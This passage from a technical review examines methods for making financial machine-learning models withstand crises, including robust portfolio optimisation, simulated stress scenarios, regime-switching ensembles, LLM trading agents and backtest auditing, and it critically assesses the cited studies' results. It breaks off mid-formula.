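The benefit may come from diversification alone. Hu (2026), in *Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection*, cites earlier evidence that portfolios optimised on estimated returns and variances don't consistently beat portfolios with equal weights. Jiahao Chen (2026), in *Wasserstein penalisation as an endogenous breadth constraint in penalised mean-variance portfolio selection*, studied a simplified version of the problem, without short selling, in which the penalty appears only in the objective. In that version, the radius only sets how diversified the portfolio is, and an ordinary portfolio with the same degree of diversification scores equally well on the data used to fit it.

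On Chinese shares, Chen's robust portfolio beat an equally weighted one by 0.3 to 0.5% a day in one period and trailed it by 0.04 to 0.05% a day in the next. Even 0.3% a day adds up to about 75% over a trading year. The robust portfolio was typically as concentrated as one with six equal holdings, so the gain probably came from a few positions that happened to do well. An ordinary portfolio with a diversification limit based on the robust portfolio's past diversification achieved about five sixths of the gain. Chen's equivalence doesn't extend to the exact problem that Blanchet and colleagues solved. Even so, anyone assessing a robust portfolio should compare it with an equally diversified ordinary one before crediting robustness with an improvement.

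Developers can also specify the conditions they fear instead of letting an adversary choose them. *Scenario-based Regularization* (2025) tested this on the 2008 crash, using portfolios trained on data from 2007 and adverse scenarios taken from 2006, a calm year. The scenarios were a poor match for the crash, and Wasserstein training could do better with a suitable radius, although nobody in 2007 could have known which radius to choose.

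### Simulated crises

If past scenarios are too few or too mild, a generator can produce more. A generator is a model that learns from historical data and then creates artificial histories for training or testing other models. The approach assumes that the next crisis will resemble something the generator can produce.

Standard generators are trained to fit the data well overall, so they can model rare outcomes poorly, as *Diachronic Sample Integration* (2026) notes. Tail-GAN and similar generators therefore learn to reproduce risk measures such as value-at-risk and expected shortfall, the average loss beyond value-at-risk. *Generative Adversarial Regression (GAR)* (2026) argues that users should judge a generator by the risk measures and decisions they care about, because fitting the extremes well isn't enough for every measure. *An Extreme Value Perspective on Learning Stress Laws* (2026)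 instead uses a known formula for the distribution of an extreme event's overall size, and a neural network only to learn how the event is spread across variables.

GRID, a generator by Serruya and Katz (2026), in *Discovery of Diverse and Realistic Financial Tail-Risk Using Generative Flow Networks*, produces year-long paths for the US economy:

1. Start from the actual values of six monthly series, including the VIX, the Nasdaq-100 stock index, the long-term interest rate and the extra yield on risky corporate bonds.
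2. Draw a change in each series, month by month, for 12 months.
3. Use a separate model to forecast the S&P 500's return over the next 12 months.
4. Score the path by the size of the forecast loss, or zero if the forecast is a gain.
5. Adjust the generator until it produces paths in proportion to their scores.

GRID should generate a path with a forecast loss of 30% three times as often as an equally plausible one with a loss of 10%. A method that only maximised the score would tend to repeat the same few disasters. Serruya and Katz tested GRID on the dot-com crash, the global financial crisis and the pandemic. They report that it produced more varied and realistic paths, and covered extreme losses better, than reinforcement learning or an established sampling method.

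The weak point is the forecast in step 3. Its R-squared was −0.48 in the dot-com test, 0.09 in the financial crisis and −0.86 in the pandemic, so it did worse than a constant forecast in the first and last. Serruya and Katz regard this as normal for return forecasts and argue that drawing paths in proportion to their scores limits the harm. But if the forecast is wrong, a "severe" path may not be severe. The evaluation covers the severity, variety and realism of the paths, but does not test whether a trading or lending model trained on them would do better in a real crisis.

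A generator fitted to past crises may also be unable to produce a new kind of crisis. GRID limits the size of each monthly change based on its training data, which keeps the paths plausible but rules out a larger shock within one month. It can combine familiar movements in new ways, but only in the series it models. The forced sales of August 2007 lasted days, barely moved the S&P 500 over the week, and depended on which funds held the same stocks and how much they had borrowed. Monthly series without data on holdings or leverage can't represent such an event. A builder can add forced selling to a simulator by hand, but then the trained model depends on the builder's assumptions about how forced selling works.

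### Hedging for a range of volatilities

Derivatives dealers face a narrower version of the problem because they often know which market parameter could cause them losses. Suppose a dealer sells an option to buy a stock in three months at today's price of $100. With no interest or dividends, the standard Black–Scholes formula gives a fair price of $3.99 if the stock's volatility is 20%, $7.97 if it is 40%, and $11.92 if it is 60%.

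A dealer who assumes 20% volatility charges $3.99 for the option and loses about $4 on average if volatility turns out to be 40%. Robust hedging prepares for the worst volatility in a range, say 20% to 40%. For this option the worst value is always the highest, so the dealer charges $7.97 and calculates the hedge with a volatility of 40%. In theory, that hedge covers the payout on every price path whose volatility stays at or below 40%. If volatility reaches 60%, the dealer still loses about $4 on average. In calm markets, the dealer loses business by charging the robust price, because a rival can offer the same option for $3.99.

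With more complicated contracts, the worst volatility can change with the stock price and the time left. A builder can train a neural network to hedge on simulated paths with many different volatilities, giving extra weight to the paths on which it does badly. Benhamou and co-authors use a cruder method, adding random noise during training. The guarantee for the simple option assumes that the volatility range is wide enough and that the dealer can trade continuously. The dealer can't trade during a sudden overnight fall, so the guarantee can fail even if volatility over the three months stays within the range.

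### Relations that hold across periods

Invariant learning looks for relations that stay the same from one period to the next and discards those that change. A typical version splits the training data into periods and adds a penalty if the best fit for one period differs from the best fit for another.

In a simplified mortgage example, the average default rate is 5% in both booms and busts. Heavy debts always raise a borrower's default probability by 2 percentage points, and light debts always lower it by 2. Living in a region where house prices have risen fast lowers the probability by 1 point in a boom, because a borrower in trouble can sell at a profit, but raises it by 2 points in a bust, because prices there fall furthest. The effects are reversed in other regions, where half of all borrowers live.

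If 95% of the training data come from booms, ordinary regression averages the two regional effects, giving 0.95 × (−1) + 0.05 × 2 = −0.85 points. An invariant model with a strong enough penalty sets the regional effect to zero. The table shows how far each model's predicted default probability is from the true one.

| Model | Error in a boom | Error in a bust |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.15 points | 2.85 points |
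| Invariant model | 1 point | 2 points |

The invariant model is less accurate in booms and more accurate in busts. Its average squared error is lower only if busts make up more than about 19% of the period in which the lender uses it.

The method assumes that a stable relation exists and that the training periods differ enough to expose the unstable ones. If every period in the data were a boom, the regional effect would be −1 point throughout, so the model would keep it and fail in the bust. The method can also discard a useful relation. In the early-warning study by Bluwstein and colleagues, global credit growth was the most important input only during the global financial crisis. A model that kept only the relations seen in every earlier crisis might well have dropped it before 2008.

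### A market maker and one-sided order flow

In *Deep Learning of Robust Market Making under Regime-Switching Order Flow*, Moret and Lillo (2026) measured how a trading policy fails when conditions change and how much of the lost performance can be recovered by training on changing conditions. A market maker constantly offers to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one, and earns the difference. If most incoming orders are purchases, the market maker keeps selling as the price rises and builds up a short position that loses money.

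In this September 2026 study, a neural network learned to set its two prices by trial and error in a simulated market. In steady flow, half of the market orders were purchases. In changing flow, the share of purchases jumped at random to a new level between 20% and 80%, after an average of 60 market orders. The table gives profits over 100 simulated sessions, as a percentage of the average profit in the first row.

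| Training | Test | Average profit | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady flow | Steady flow | 100% | 10% |
| Steady flow | Changing flow | −39% | 34% |
| Changing flow | Changing flow | 37% | 11% |

The policy trained on steady flow repeatedly reached its limit of eight units held or owed, and its losses came at those times. The policy trained on changing flow rarely reached the limit. Its profit was 37%, but better training may not recover the other 63%, since a market with one-sided flow may offer less profit.

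The recovery can't be credited to the training data alone. The second policy also received two new inputs: an estimate of the current direction of orders, made with Adams and MacKay's change-point method, and a measure of how exposed its own offers were. Moret and Lillo also changed several training settings and doubled the number of training sessions, and they didn't test these changes separately. The result therefore supports the combination of changing flow, regime detection and longer training.

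Moret and Lillo then tested the second policy on flow patterns outside its training. When the typical length of a regime varied at random, the policy's average profit fell by 6%. When one-sided pressure also tended to continue from one regime to the next, profit fell by 16%. Further training that used the worst-performing scenarios more often raised average profit by about 14% and 17% in the two tests and reduced its standard deviation by a quarter. This method resembles the robust objective, but with a pool of 256 scenarios in place of all distributions within a radius. Some of the gain came from the extra training alone. Focusing on bad scenarios added 9% and 7% compared with the same amount of training on randomly chosen ones, though that comparison rests on a single training run.

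The simulated traders place orders at random and never react to the market maker's strategy. In a real crisis, other traders might withdraw or trade against a market maker they know is in trouble. The profits also exclude fees and the cost of closing the final position.

### Sensitivity to small changes in the inputs

The Wasserstein adversary can shift every case in the data slightly, so robust training favours models whose outputs don't change much when their inputs do. In *Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress*, Baviskar (2025) asks whether models are more sensitive to such changes in stressed markets. Using LendingClub loans from 2014 and 2015, Baviskar trained one model on loans from calm periods, with the VIX below 15, and another on loans from stressed periods, with the VIX above 20. Baviskar then made small changes to the inputs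 of 2,000 test loans per group, choosing the changes to harm the models' predictions as much as possible.

The AUC fell by 0.045 in the calm group and by 0.088 in the stressed group, almost twice as much. Other measures don't show the same pattern. Accuracy fell by 40 percentage points in the calm group and 38 in the stressed group, and the expected loss per loan rose by $334 in the calm group and $320 in the stressed group. The claim that stress doubles a model's fragility therefore depends on which measure is used.

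Both models had an almost perfect AUC of 1.0000 before any changes. Models can't normally score that high using only data from loan applications, so the inputs probably included information recorded after the borrowers had defaulted or repaid. The loans also come from two years without a financial crisis. Because each group had a separate model, the difference between the groups may come from the models instead of the market. A lender could make the test more informative by applying one model to loans from both calm and crisis years, using only inputs known on the day of application.

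## Adapting a model after the market has changed

Robust training takes place before launch, so it covers only the conditions that the builder thought to include. When the market moves beyond them, the firm has to change its model. It can retrain the model, correct its output, shift weight between several models or switch to another one. Most of these remedies need data from the new conditions, and little is available in the first weeks of a crisis.

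### How much history to keep

The training window is the period of past data used to fit a model. Twenty days after an abrupt change in the average of a daily series, a 250-day window contains only 20 days of new data, so its estimate reflects 8% of the change. A 20-day window reflects all of it, but its standard error is about 3.5 times larger (the square root of 250/20). If the series is equally noisy before and after the change, the short window has the lower expected squared error only if the average has moved by more than about 0.23 daily standard deviations.

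The best window therefore depends on what the model estimates. Suppose a crisis cuts the average daily return from zero to −0.2% and raises daily volatility from 1% to 3%. The table shows typical estimates 20 days later, with their standard errors.

| Quantity | True value | 250-day window | 20-day window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily volatility | 3% | 1.3% ± 0.1 | 3% ± 0.5 |
| Average daily return | −0.2% | −0.02% ± 0.08 | −0.2% ± 0.67 |

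The short window gives a much better estimate of volatility. Its estimate of the average return is so noisy that the typical error is more than three times that of the long window, even though the long window's estimate barely reflects the change. A firm can use a short window for its risk estimates and a long one for its return forecasts.

Past performance is an unreliable guide to how long a model's memory should be. *Deep Incremental Learning for Financial Temporal Tabular Datasets with Distribution Shifts* (Wong and Barahona, 2023) uses data from Numerai, a hedge fund that publishes disguised stock data and invites outsiders to predict how the stocks will rank. One of the paper's simpler models tracked how well each input had worked, using an average that gave the latest week a weight of α and the previous average a weight of 1 − α. Between May 2018 and December 2019, the best of six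 values of α was 0.02, a memory of roughly 50 weeks. From April 2020 to June 2023 it was 0.005, or about 200 weeks. Averages with a long memory did relatively well in the worst months of that later period, when a firm might have been tempted to shorten its window.

### When the crisis ends

A model that has adapted to a crisis is wrong again once calm returns. Suppose a firm's model predicts tomorrow's return as a multiple of today's. The true multiple is −0.1 in calm markets, where moves partly reverse, and +0.1 in a crisis, where they continue. The firm refits the model daily by least squares on the last 250 days of returns.

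Least squares weights each day by the square of that day's return, so when volatility triples, one crisis day counts as much as nine calm days. Ignoring noise, the estimated multiple turns positive after 25 trading days of crisis, or five weeks. If the crisis lasts 100 days, the multiple reaches +0.07 by the end. The crisis days start to drop out of the window only 150 days later, and the estimate doesn't turn negative again until 225 trading days, or almost 11 months, after the crisis ends.

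If the builder scaled the data so that every day counted equally, the multiple would still be −0.02 at the end of the crisis, so the model would have bet on reversals throughout. With a 20-day window, the model would unlearn the crisis pattern in 18 days, but the multiple's standard error would be about 0.22, more than twice the size of the effect.

The lender that retrained on the pandemic year had the same problem when income support ended. Firms can limit the damage by saving their pre-crisis model and running it alongside the new one to see when the old model starts to perform better again. They should also save the crisis version, because a rolling training window eventually drops the crisis data and leaves the model unprepared for the next crisis.

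### Retraining at intervals

Incremental retraining refits a model on a schedule, adding new data and sometimes dropping old data. Numerai's history shows why a firm might want to retrain this way. From September 2019 to March 2023, the fund's largest drawdown was below 5%. It then lost money for four months in a row, and the drawdown exceeded 33%. The losses began in the month several US banks failed, but Wong and Barahona don't establish what caused them.

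Wong and Barahona divided the test period into "bull" and "bear" periods based on how well the combined predictions of Numerai's participants had performed, not on share prices. The average weekly correlation between predictions and outcomes was 0.021 in the bull period (April 2020 to 10 February 2023) and −0.006 in the bear period (17 February to 30 June 2023).

The main models used XGBoost. To avoid relying on one training window, Wong and Barahona trained five models on the latest 800, 700, 600, 500 and 400 weeks of data and averaged their predictions. The averaged predictions were better than a single model's, but all the improvement came in the bull period.

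This is unsurprising given when the model was retrained. A prediction can't be checked for at least five weeks, and Wong and Barahona allowed 15 weeks to be safe. They retrained the single model about once a year. The retraining due at the start of the bear period could use outcomes only up to early November 2022, and data from the bear period would not have been available until its last five weeks. Even then, one extra week of data would have made little difference in a 400-week window. The study is therefore a fair test of routine retraining, but it can't show whether faster retraining would have helped.

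A hedge limited losses more than retraining did. Wong and Barahona built a second strategy that bought the stocks their models disagreed on most and sold those the models agreed on most. They gave this strategy either 60% of the portfolio or nothing, depending on how it had done over the previous 50 weeks. The combination had a Sharpe ratio of 1.32, compared with 0.96 for Numerai's example model, and its largest drawdown was about 90% smaller, measured in prediction scores instead of money. Part of the difference came from a better set of underlying models, and the result depends heavily on one bad 20-week period.

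*DoubleAdapt* (Zhao, Kong and Shen, 2023) trains a stock-forecasting model to adapt well when it is updated on new data. The training uses many past episodes, each consisting of some recent data and the period that followed. One component learns to transform new data to look more like the old, and another learns starting parameters that need only a small update. This is useful if future changes resemble past ones, but if nearly all the training episodes contain slow drift, the model has few examples from which to learn how to update in a crisis.

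### A correction layer over an old model

A lender can also leave the old model alone and add a correction to its scores. Lesnik and Schäfer did this with the Fannie Mae mortgages from before and after the 2008 crisis:

1. Train one model on loans from 2006 and another on loans from 2010.
2. Search both sets of loans for simple rules, such as "credit score below 706".
3. Score the 2010 borrowers with both models and record the difference.
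4. Give each rule a number of points, chosen so that the points a borrower collects add up to roughly that difference.
5. Add the points to the old model's score.

The finished layer had 15 rules with one condition each, plus a constant. On 2010 loans held out for testing, the corrected old model came close to the new model's AUC. Its predictions also closely matched actual default rates in five credit-score bands.

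A validator can read the rules to see where the old model was wrong. By 2010, borrowers with high debts relative to income were riskier than the 2006 model predicted, while loans that were small relative to the value of the home were safer. But the points for a single rule can be misleading because most borrowers meet several conditions at once.

The method doesn't speed up adaptation, because it starts with a fully trained new model, which a lender could simply use instead. Lesnik and Schäfer present the layer mainly as a diagnostic tool.

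A lender that needs a faster method could instead fit a small correction directly to recent outcomes. The simplest version moves every score by the same amount on the log-odds scale, as in the LendingClub example. When defaults are rare, the standard error of this shift is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of defaults, so 100 defaults are enough to estimate the level of risk to within roughly 10%. To observe that many defaults, the lender would need about 1,700 loans with known outcomes at a default rate of 6%, or about 17,000 at the 0.58% rate of the 2010 mortgages. If a group accounts for a fifth of the defaults, estimating a separate correction for it with the same precision requires five times as many loans in total.

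The lender still has to wait for those outcomes. But one advantage of a correction over retraining is that the lender can remove it when the crisis ends and get the old model back unchanged.

### Reweighting several models

An ensemble combines the predictions of several models. If each model relies on different data, a firm can adapt to a changed market by adjusting the weight of each model. *A Novel Dynamic Ensemble Learning (DEL) Framework to Combat The Dataset Shift* (Zhang, Andreeva and Dong, 2025) tested this on loss given default, the share of a debt that the lender loses when the borrower defaults. The data covered 3,058 defaulted debts of 715 US companies from 1987 to 2020.

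Zhang and colleagues trained single models on debts from 1987 to 2009 and tested them on later ones. The neural network's mean squared error rose from 0.05 to 0.50, and it predicted a loss of 461% on one debt. A random forest can't predict a loss larger than any in its training data, because it averages those losses, and its error rose only to 0.16. Lenders can cap predictions at 100%, but Zhang and colleagues report that this improves accuracy only slightly.

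They then compared four rules for setting the weights separately for each new debt:

- **Clusters:** divide the training data into groups of similar debts, train a model on each, and give more weight to models whose group is close to the new debt.
- **Distance:** do the same with random samples in place of clusters.
- **Predicted error:** train a further model to estimate how wrong each model will be, and weight each by 1 divided by the square of that estimate.
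- **Input range:** train each model on a random selection of inputs, and ignore any model that uses an input whose value lies outside the range in the training data.

The table gives the mean squared error over five test periods, each later than the training data. LightGBM is a fast method for building boosted decision trees.

| Method | Random forest | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 0.1226 | 0.1216 |
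| Random selections of inputs, equal weights | 0.1171 | 0.1179 |
| Weighted by cluster | 0.1230 | 0.1174 |
| Weighted by distance | 0.1165 | 0.1156 |
| Weighted by predicted error | 0.1145 | 0.1147 |
| Weighted by input range | 0.1139 | 0.1118 |

The input-range rule was the most accurate for all six types of model Zhang and colleagues tried. It cut LightGBM's error by 8%. About three fifths of that gain came from the changing weights and the rest from the varied inputs. The cluster rule did poorly, probably because the groups it found in the training data didn't match later debts.

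The input-range rule needs no new outcomes, so a lender can apply it on the first day of a crisis. Its weakness is that many inputs may leave their historical range together. With 12 inputs, as in this study, and six in each model, the rule removes half the models when one input is out of range, about 91% when three are, and more than 99% when five are. It also discards the inputs that have changed most, which may be the best evidence of how severe the crisis is.

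Like other checks on inputs, the rule can't detect concept shift. Zhang and colleagues think covariate shift matters more in their data, because the distribution of every input changed significantly while that of the losses did not. That reasoning is weak because, if the inputs affect losses, a change in their distribution should normally change the distribution of losses too, unless the effects cancel out. Stable losses may even be a sign that the relation between inputs and losses has shifted. The reported errors are also averages over long periods, so they don't show how the rule performed in 2008 or 2020.

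### A separate model for each regime

A firm can train one model on calm data and another on crisis data, then use a regime detector to switch between them. Al Ridhawi, Haj Ali and Al Osman (2026), in *Adaptive Regime-Aware Stock Price Prediction Using Autoencoder-Gated Dual Node Transformers*, built such a system for 20 large US stocks. They trained it on data from 1982 to 2010 and tested it on data from 2017 to March 2025.

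The detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and tries to reconstruct it. It learned only from days when the VIX was below its 75th percentile, so it reconstructs calm days well and unusual days badly. One forecasting network trained on the 95% of days with the lowest reconstruction error, and a second trained on the remaining 5%, about a year and a half of trading days. The second network also received extra inputs, such as the level of the VIX and the time until a company's next earnings report.

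The final forecast is a weighted average of the two networks' forecasts. A controller trained by reinforcement learning adjusts the weights and the threshold for classifying a day as unusual. The table shows the average percentage error in forecasting the next day's closing price.

| System | All days | Low VIX | Medium VIX | High VIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.80% | 0.70% | 0.90% | 1.50% |
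| Two networks, always weighted equally | 0.68% | 0.60% | 0.75% | 1.10% |
| Two networks with the controller | 0.59% | 0.52% | 0.65% | 0.85% |

The version with equal weights, which never switches, achieved more than half of the improvement. Al Ridhawi and colleagues also tried a single network that received the detector's reading as an input, and its error was 0.63%. Separate networks therefore added little once the model had information about the regime.

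The full system's accuracy is suspiciously high. It predicted the direction of the next day's move correctly 72% of the time, compared with 54% for always predicting a rise. The 20 stocks tested are large and heavily traded, so they should offer few patterns that easy to exploit, and the result needs independent replication. They all come from the current S&P 500, which excludes companies that failed, and the test leaves out trading costs. During the pandemic crash the controller lowered the threshold sharply but took several months to raise it again. The study doesn't measure how much harm a wrong or late switch would do.

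Suppose two models each make one prediction a day. The calm model is wrong 10% of the time in calm periods and 40% in a crisis, while the crisis model is wrong 30% of the time in calm periods and 20% in a crisis. In either period, using the wrong model adds an average of 0.2 errors a day. The table compares switching between the models with always using the calm model.

| Length of crisis | Errors avoided by a perfect switch | Errors avoided if both switches are 20 days late |
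|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 20 | 12 |
| 40 days | 8 | 0 |
| 20 days | 4 | −4 |

If the crisis lasts only 20 days, the firm switches to the crisis model just as the crisis ends. With these error rates, switching helps only if the crisis lasts more than twice as long as the delay.

False alarms can cause more errors than delays do. In Hammond's comparison of detectors, rolling volatility raised 2.5 false alarms a year. If each keeps the crisis model in use for 20 days, the firm makes 10 extra errors a year, or 40 over four calm years. That is more than three times as many as the crisis model prevents in a 100-day crisis when the firm switches models late.

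Blending the models' forecasts reduces the damage from choosing the wrong model. Suppose that in each regime the right model's forecast is exact and the other is off by 4 points. An equal blend is always off by 2, for a squared error of 4. Switching between the models gives a squared error of 0 when the choice is right and 16 when it is wrong, so it beats the blend on average only if the choice is right more than 75% of the time. That may be why the equal-weight version did so well. A firm that doesn't expect its detector to be that reliable should blend its models.

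### Models that adapt from context

In-context learning lets some pretrained models adapt without retraining. A user includes recent examples in the input, and the model infers the current pattern from them while its parameters stay fixed. These models are usually transformers, networks that weigh every part of their input against the others.

*In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (Dudley, Bi and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when the pattern changes partway through the examples. An ideal forecaster that didn't know when the change happened would fit a separate model to the data after each possible date and average the forecasts, giving more weight to the dates that explain the data better. Adams and MacKay's change-point method similarly weighs every possible date.

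Dudley and colleagues prove that when a linear relation breaks once, a transformer can approximate this average as closely as desired. The network has to be larger when the break could have happened on more dates. The proof shows that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them.

Dudley and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial sequences of 30 examples, with a break between the 10th and the 20th, and tested them on 5,000 sequences with a break at the 12th. Transformers without information about the date learned to come close to the ideal average, but their error at the break jumped to almost ten times its starting level, and they needed several more examples to recover. A transformer that received this information just after the break recovered after one bad prediction. One that received it in advance avoided the large error but still had to learn the new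 relation from scratch. The transformers without it were also less accurate before the break, because their predictions already allowed for one.

These transformers had trained on thousands of sequences, each containing a break. A model pretrained mostly on stable series might keep relying on old examples for much longer. The user also still has to choose a window, in this case how much history to supply. Three years of daily data contain about 750 examples, so 20 days after a break, fewer than 3% of them date from after it.

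Dudley and colleagues tested TabPFN, a pretrained model for tabular data that its developers described in *Nature* in 2025, on financial forecasting. It predicted the next day's value of the S&P 500 and of the main US overnight interest rate, using about three years of data as context. Adding the number of business days to or from the nearest Federal Reserve announcement lowered the average error for both series, which shows that information about timing can help a pretrained model. But the Fed publishes its meeting dates in advance, and nobody knows when a crisis will start. The researchers also averaged the errors over all days, so the test can't show how quickly TabPFN adapts to an unexpected break.

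### Language models as traders

A language model can read news and market data and then choose trades, so in principle it could recognise a crisis from context. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (2025) introduced FINSABER, a framework for testing such strategies over longer periods and on more stocks than earlier studies. In these tests, the strategies were too cautious in bull markets, where they trailed a passive investment, and too aggressive in bear markets, where they lost heavily.

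*Market Regime Council for Dynamic Credit Assignment in Multi-Agent LLM Decision Systems* (Pei, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tried to correct this with a council of agents, all running on the language model Qwen3-VL. One agent studies prices, another studies blockchain activity, and the third studies economic news and sentiment. Each agent proposes a portfolio, each pair debates a joint portfolio, and a further call to the model combines all three views. The system uses Shapley values to estimate how much each agent has contributed to past performance, giving more weight to recent results. It then adjusts the agents' influence according to whether the market has risen or fallen over the past 30 days.

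The test covered 13 crypto-assets from March 2023 to December 2025 and ran the system five times. Before trading costs, the council had an average Sharpe ratio of 1.51, compared with 1.14 for an equally weighted portfolio of the same assets. Its largest drawdown was 34%, compared with 43% for the equally weighted portfolio. But the council traded so much that a cost of 0.1% per trade would take almost 13% of the portfolio each year. That cost lowered its Sharpe ratio to 1.23 and the equally weighted portfolio's to 1.13, which removed almost three quarters of the council's advantage.

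Adapting the agents' influence explains only part of the result. With everything else unchanged, it raised the Sharpe ratio by 0.137 over equal weights. The debates added little by themselves, as every pair of agents did worse than the price agent alone, which had a Sharpe ratio of 1.54 but a drawdown of 47.5%.

Pei and colleagues broke one run down by regime, and the results fit FINSABER's finding about bear markets. Four of the five rival language-model systems held 7% to 8% of their money in cash in every regime, and the fifth held less than 1%. The council raised its cash from 8% in bull markets to 28% in bear markets, partly because of fixed rules its developers wrote to cut positions after losses. The extra cash limited the council's bear-market drawdown to 19%, compared with 26% to 30% for the rivals, but four of the five rivals had a similar or better Sharpe ratio in those markets.

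The equally weighted portfolio gained 10% over the "bear" days, because each day's label depends on the previous 30 days and prices often recovered while the label still applied. The test therefore provides little evidence about performance in a long decline. Qwen3-VL came out in 2025, so its training data may include part of the test period. Stronger models have appeared since, but a firm considering one would need to test it on market data from after that model's training ended, with trading costs included.

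## Testing the claim that a model can withstand a crisis

A firm needs evidence that its model will withstand a crisis, whether it trains the model for bad conditions or adapts it later. The usual evidence is a backtest, which simulates how the model would have performed on past data. Backtests tend to overstate a model's performance, because its builder already knows what happened and can try many versions.

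### The tests, in order

The basic tool is the walk-forward test. The tester trains the model on data up to the end of 2006, tests it on 2007, adds 2007 to the training data, tests it on 2008, and so on. Every choice that depends on data, including which inputs to use and how to scale them, has to be made using only the training data available at that point.

The training data and the test period must also be separated by a gap, because the outcome recorded for a training example can depend on events after its date. Default is usually defined over 12 months, so a model tested on applicants from January 2008 can train only on loans made before January 2007. A model that forecasts 20-day returns needs a gap of 20 trading days. The firm should lengthen the gap by the time it takes to collect outcomes and approve a new model, since it would face those delays in use too.

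A walk-forward test covers each crisis only once, and the early ones with little training data. To get more from the few crises on record, the tester can hold out one whole crisis at a time, with a buffer on both sides, and train the model on everything else. This shows whether a model that has learned from other crises can cope with an unfamiliar one, but not what a firm would have earned, because the training data include later years. Even a perfect record proves little, because if crises are independent, a model with a 39% chance of failing in each would still pass six out of six about one time in 20.

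The tester should report results separately for calm and crisis periods and state how many crises each figure is based on. In the error-gap example, the overall error was 11.5%, but the error in crises was 40%. Labels made with hindsight are fine for this scoring, but any regime estimate that the model uses must be filtered. *FR-LUX* (Zhang, 2025) reports a trading system's results for every combination of four market regimes and five levels of trading costs, from zero to 0.5%.

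A test should include higher trading costs during a crisis, because trading becomes more expensive then and a defensive model may trade most. A strategy that replaces its whole portfolio ten times a year at a cost of 0.1% each time pays 1% a year. If half of that trading takes place in a crisis that raises the cost to 0.5%, the strategy pays 3%. *Mean–Variance Portfolio Selection by Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that, at a cost of 0.5%, two standard reinforcement learning agents fell even further behind its own method, which traded much less.

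The model should then beat a simple rule that faces the same costs, delay and borrowing limit. One good candidate cuts exposure when volatility rises:

share invested = target volatility / recent volatility, up to 100%.

With a volatility target of 10%, the rule invests half the portfolio when volatility is 20% and a quarter when it is 40%. Unless testers compare a model with a simple strategy like this, they can mistake market exposure for skill. In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested four reinforcement learning agents on Netflix shares from October 2022 to April 2023. The best two each gained 42.9%, while an investor who held the shares throughout would have gained 43.1%.

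The tester should compare the model with the strongest simple rule available. *Multimodal Deep Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Optimization* (2024) ran its benchmarks on data from 2018 and 2019, and the best one simply bought equal amounts of every asset and held them.

The last test uses conditions worse than any in the data. For a trading model, the tester can double the price falls of a recorded crisis, raise every correlation to 0.9, or stop all trading for five days. For a lending model, the scenario might combine mass unemployment with a sudden end to income support. Simulated crises can add variety, but only of the kinds their generator can produce.

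Testers can also work backwards, making the scenario worse until the firm fails and then judging whether that scenario is plausible. Suppose a fund with a leverage of 2 can survive a loss of up to 25%, and its model needs a day to react. A one-day fall of more than 12.5% would ruin the fund before the model could react. The S&P 500 fell by about 20% on 19 October 1987. Tests like this depend on the tester's assumptions, so they can expose a weakness but can't prove that a model is safe.

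### An agent that moved to cash in March 2020

Benhamou, Saltiel and colleagues (2020) claimed in *Detecting and adapting to crisis pattern with context based Deep Reinforcement Learning* that their trading agent could detect and anticipate a crisis such as the pandemic. They trained the agent with reinforcement learning, which teaches an agent to choose actions that earn a high reward. Every trading day, the agent decided how to divide a portfolio among three investment strategies and cash. It could not borrow or sell short.

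Two neural networks fed a final layer that set the four portfolio shares. One network took as input each strategy's returns and 20-day volatility, for the current day and for 1, 2, 3, 4, 20 and 60 trading days earlier. The other took data on the market context, including the correlation between stocks and bonds, an index of risk aversion, and an index of whether economic data had beaten expectations.

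The agent trained by replaying the years 2010 to 2015 many times. At the end of each replay it received a reward, either its total profit after a 0.1% commission or its Sharpe ratio. The algorithm then adjusted the networks' parameters slightly in the direction that would have raised the reward. Reusing the same price history assumes that the agent's trades don't move prices. Benhamou and colleagues used 2016 and 2017 to choose settings such as the learning rate, and tested the agent from January 2018 to March 2020.

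The researchers built 32 variants of the agent from five choices with two options each: the reward, the type of network, whether to add noise during training, whether to include the market context, and whether to show the agent its previous allocation. The table compares the best variant for each reward with the other portfolios. The Markowitz portfolio minimises variance for a required return, and they recalculated it every three months.

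| Portfolio | Annual return | Volatility | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | −6.3% | 6.1% | Negative |
| Strategy 2 | −2.1% | 6.5% | Negative |
| Strategy 3 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 0.53 |
| Markowitz portfolio | 0.7% | 4.3% | 0.17 |
| Best agent rewarded for profit | 8.8% | 4.5% | 1.95 |
| Best agent rewarded for Sharpe ratio | 8.6% | 4.2% | 2.08 |

The best agent held strategy 3 most of the time and occasionally moved everything into cash. It did so during the pandemic crash and returned to strategy 3 in March, as prices began to recover.

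### Auditing the result

The test data come after the training data, and the simulation includes trading costs. Benhamou and colleagues also published the results of all 32 variants, so readers can check how typical the headline figures are.

The headline variants are not typical of the 32 tested. Only 13 variants beat strategy 3, and three lost 5.1% a year. The average return was 3.8%, and the median variant had a Sharpe ratio of 0.52, so a typical variant did no better than holding strategy 3 throughout. The headline variants are the ones that did best on the test data for each reward, so nobody could have picked them that way in January 2018. If the researchers had chosen one variant by its results in 2016 and 2017 and reported only that one, the number of variants would not matter.

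Most of the agent's lead also came from one event. Over the whole test, the best variant gained 21% and strategy 3 about 9%. But Benhamou and colleagues describe the agent's lead before 2020 as slight, so most of the 12-point difference must have arisen in the first three months of 2020. The test ends about a week after the US stock market's low point, so missing the recovery after moving to cash would barely lower an agent's result.

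None of the benchmarks cut exposure when volatility rose. The agent received volatility as an input, so it may have learned little more than that rule. The Sharpe ratios are also somewhat inflated because they omit the risk-free rate.

### How good can luck look?

Suppose 32 strategies have no skill, so that each has a true Sharpe ratio of zero. Over T years, their measured annual ratios will vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√T, which is 0.67 for 2.25 years. The best of N independent strategies should be about

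(1 − γ) × z(1 − 1/N) + γ × z(1 − 1/(N × e))

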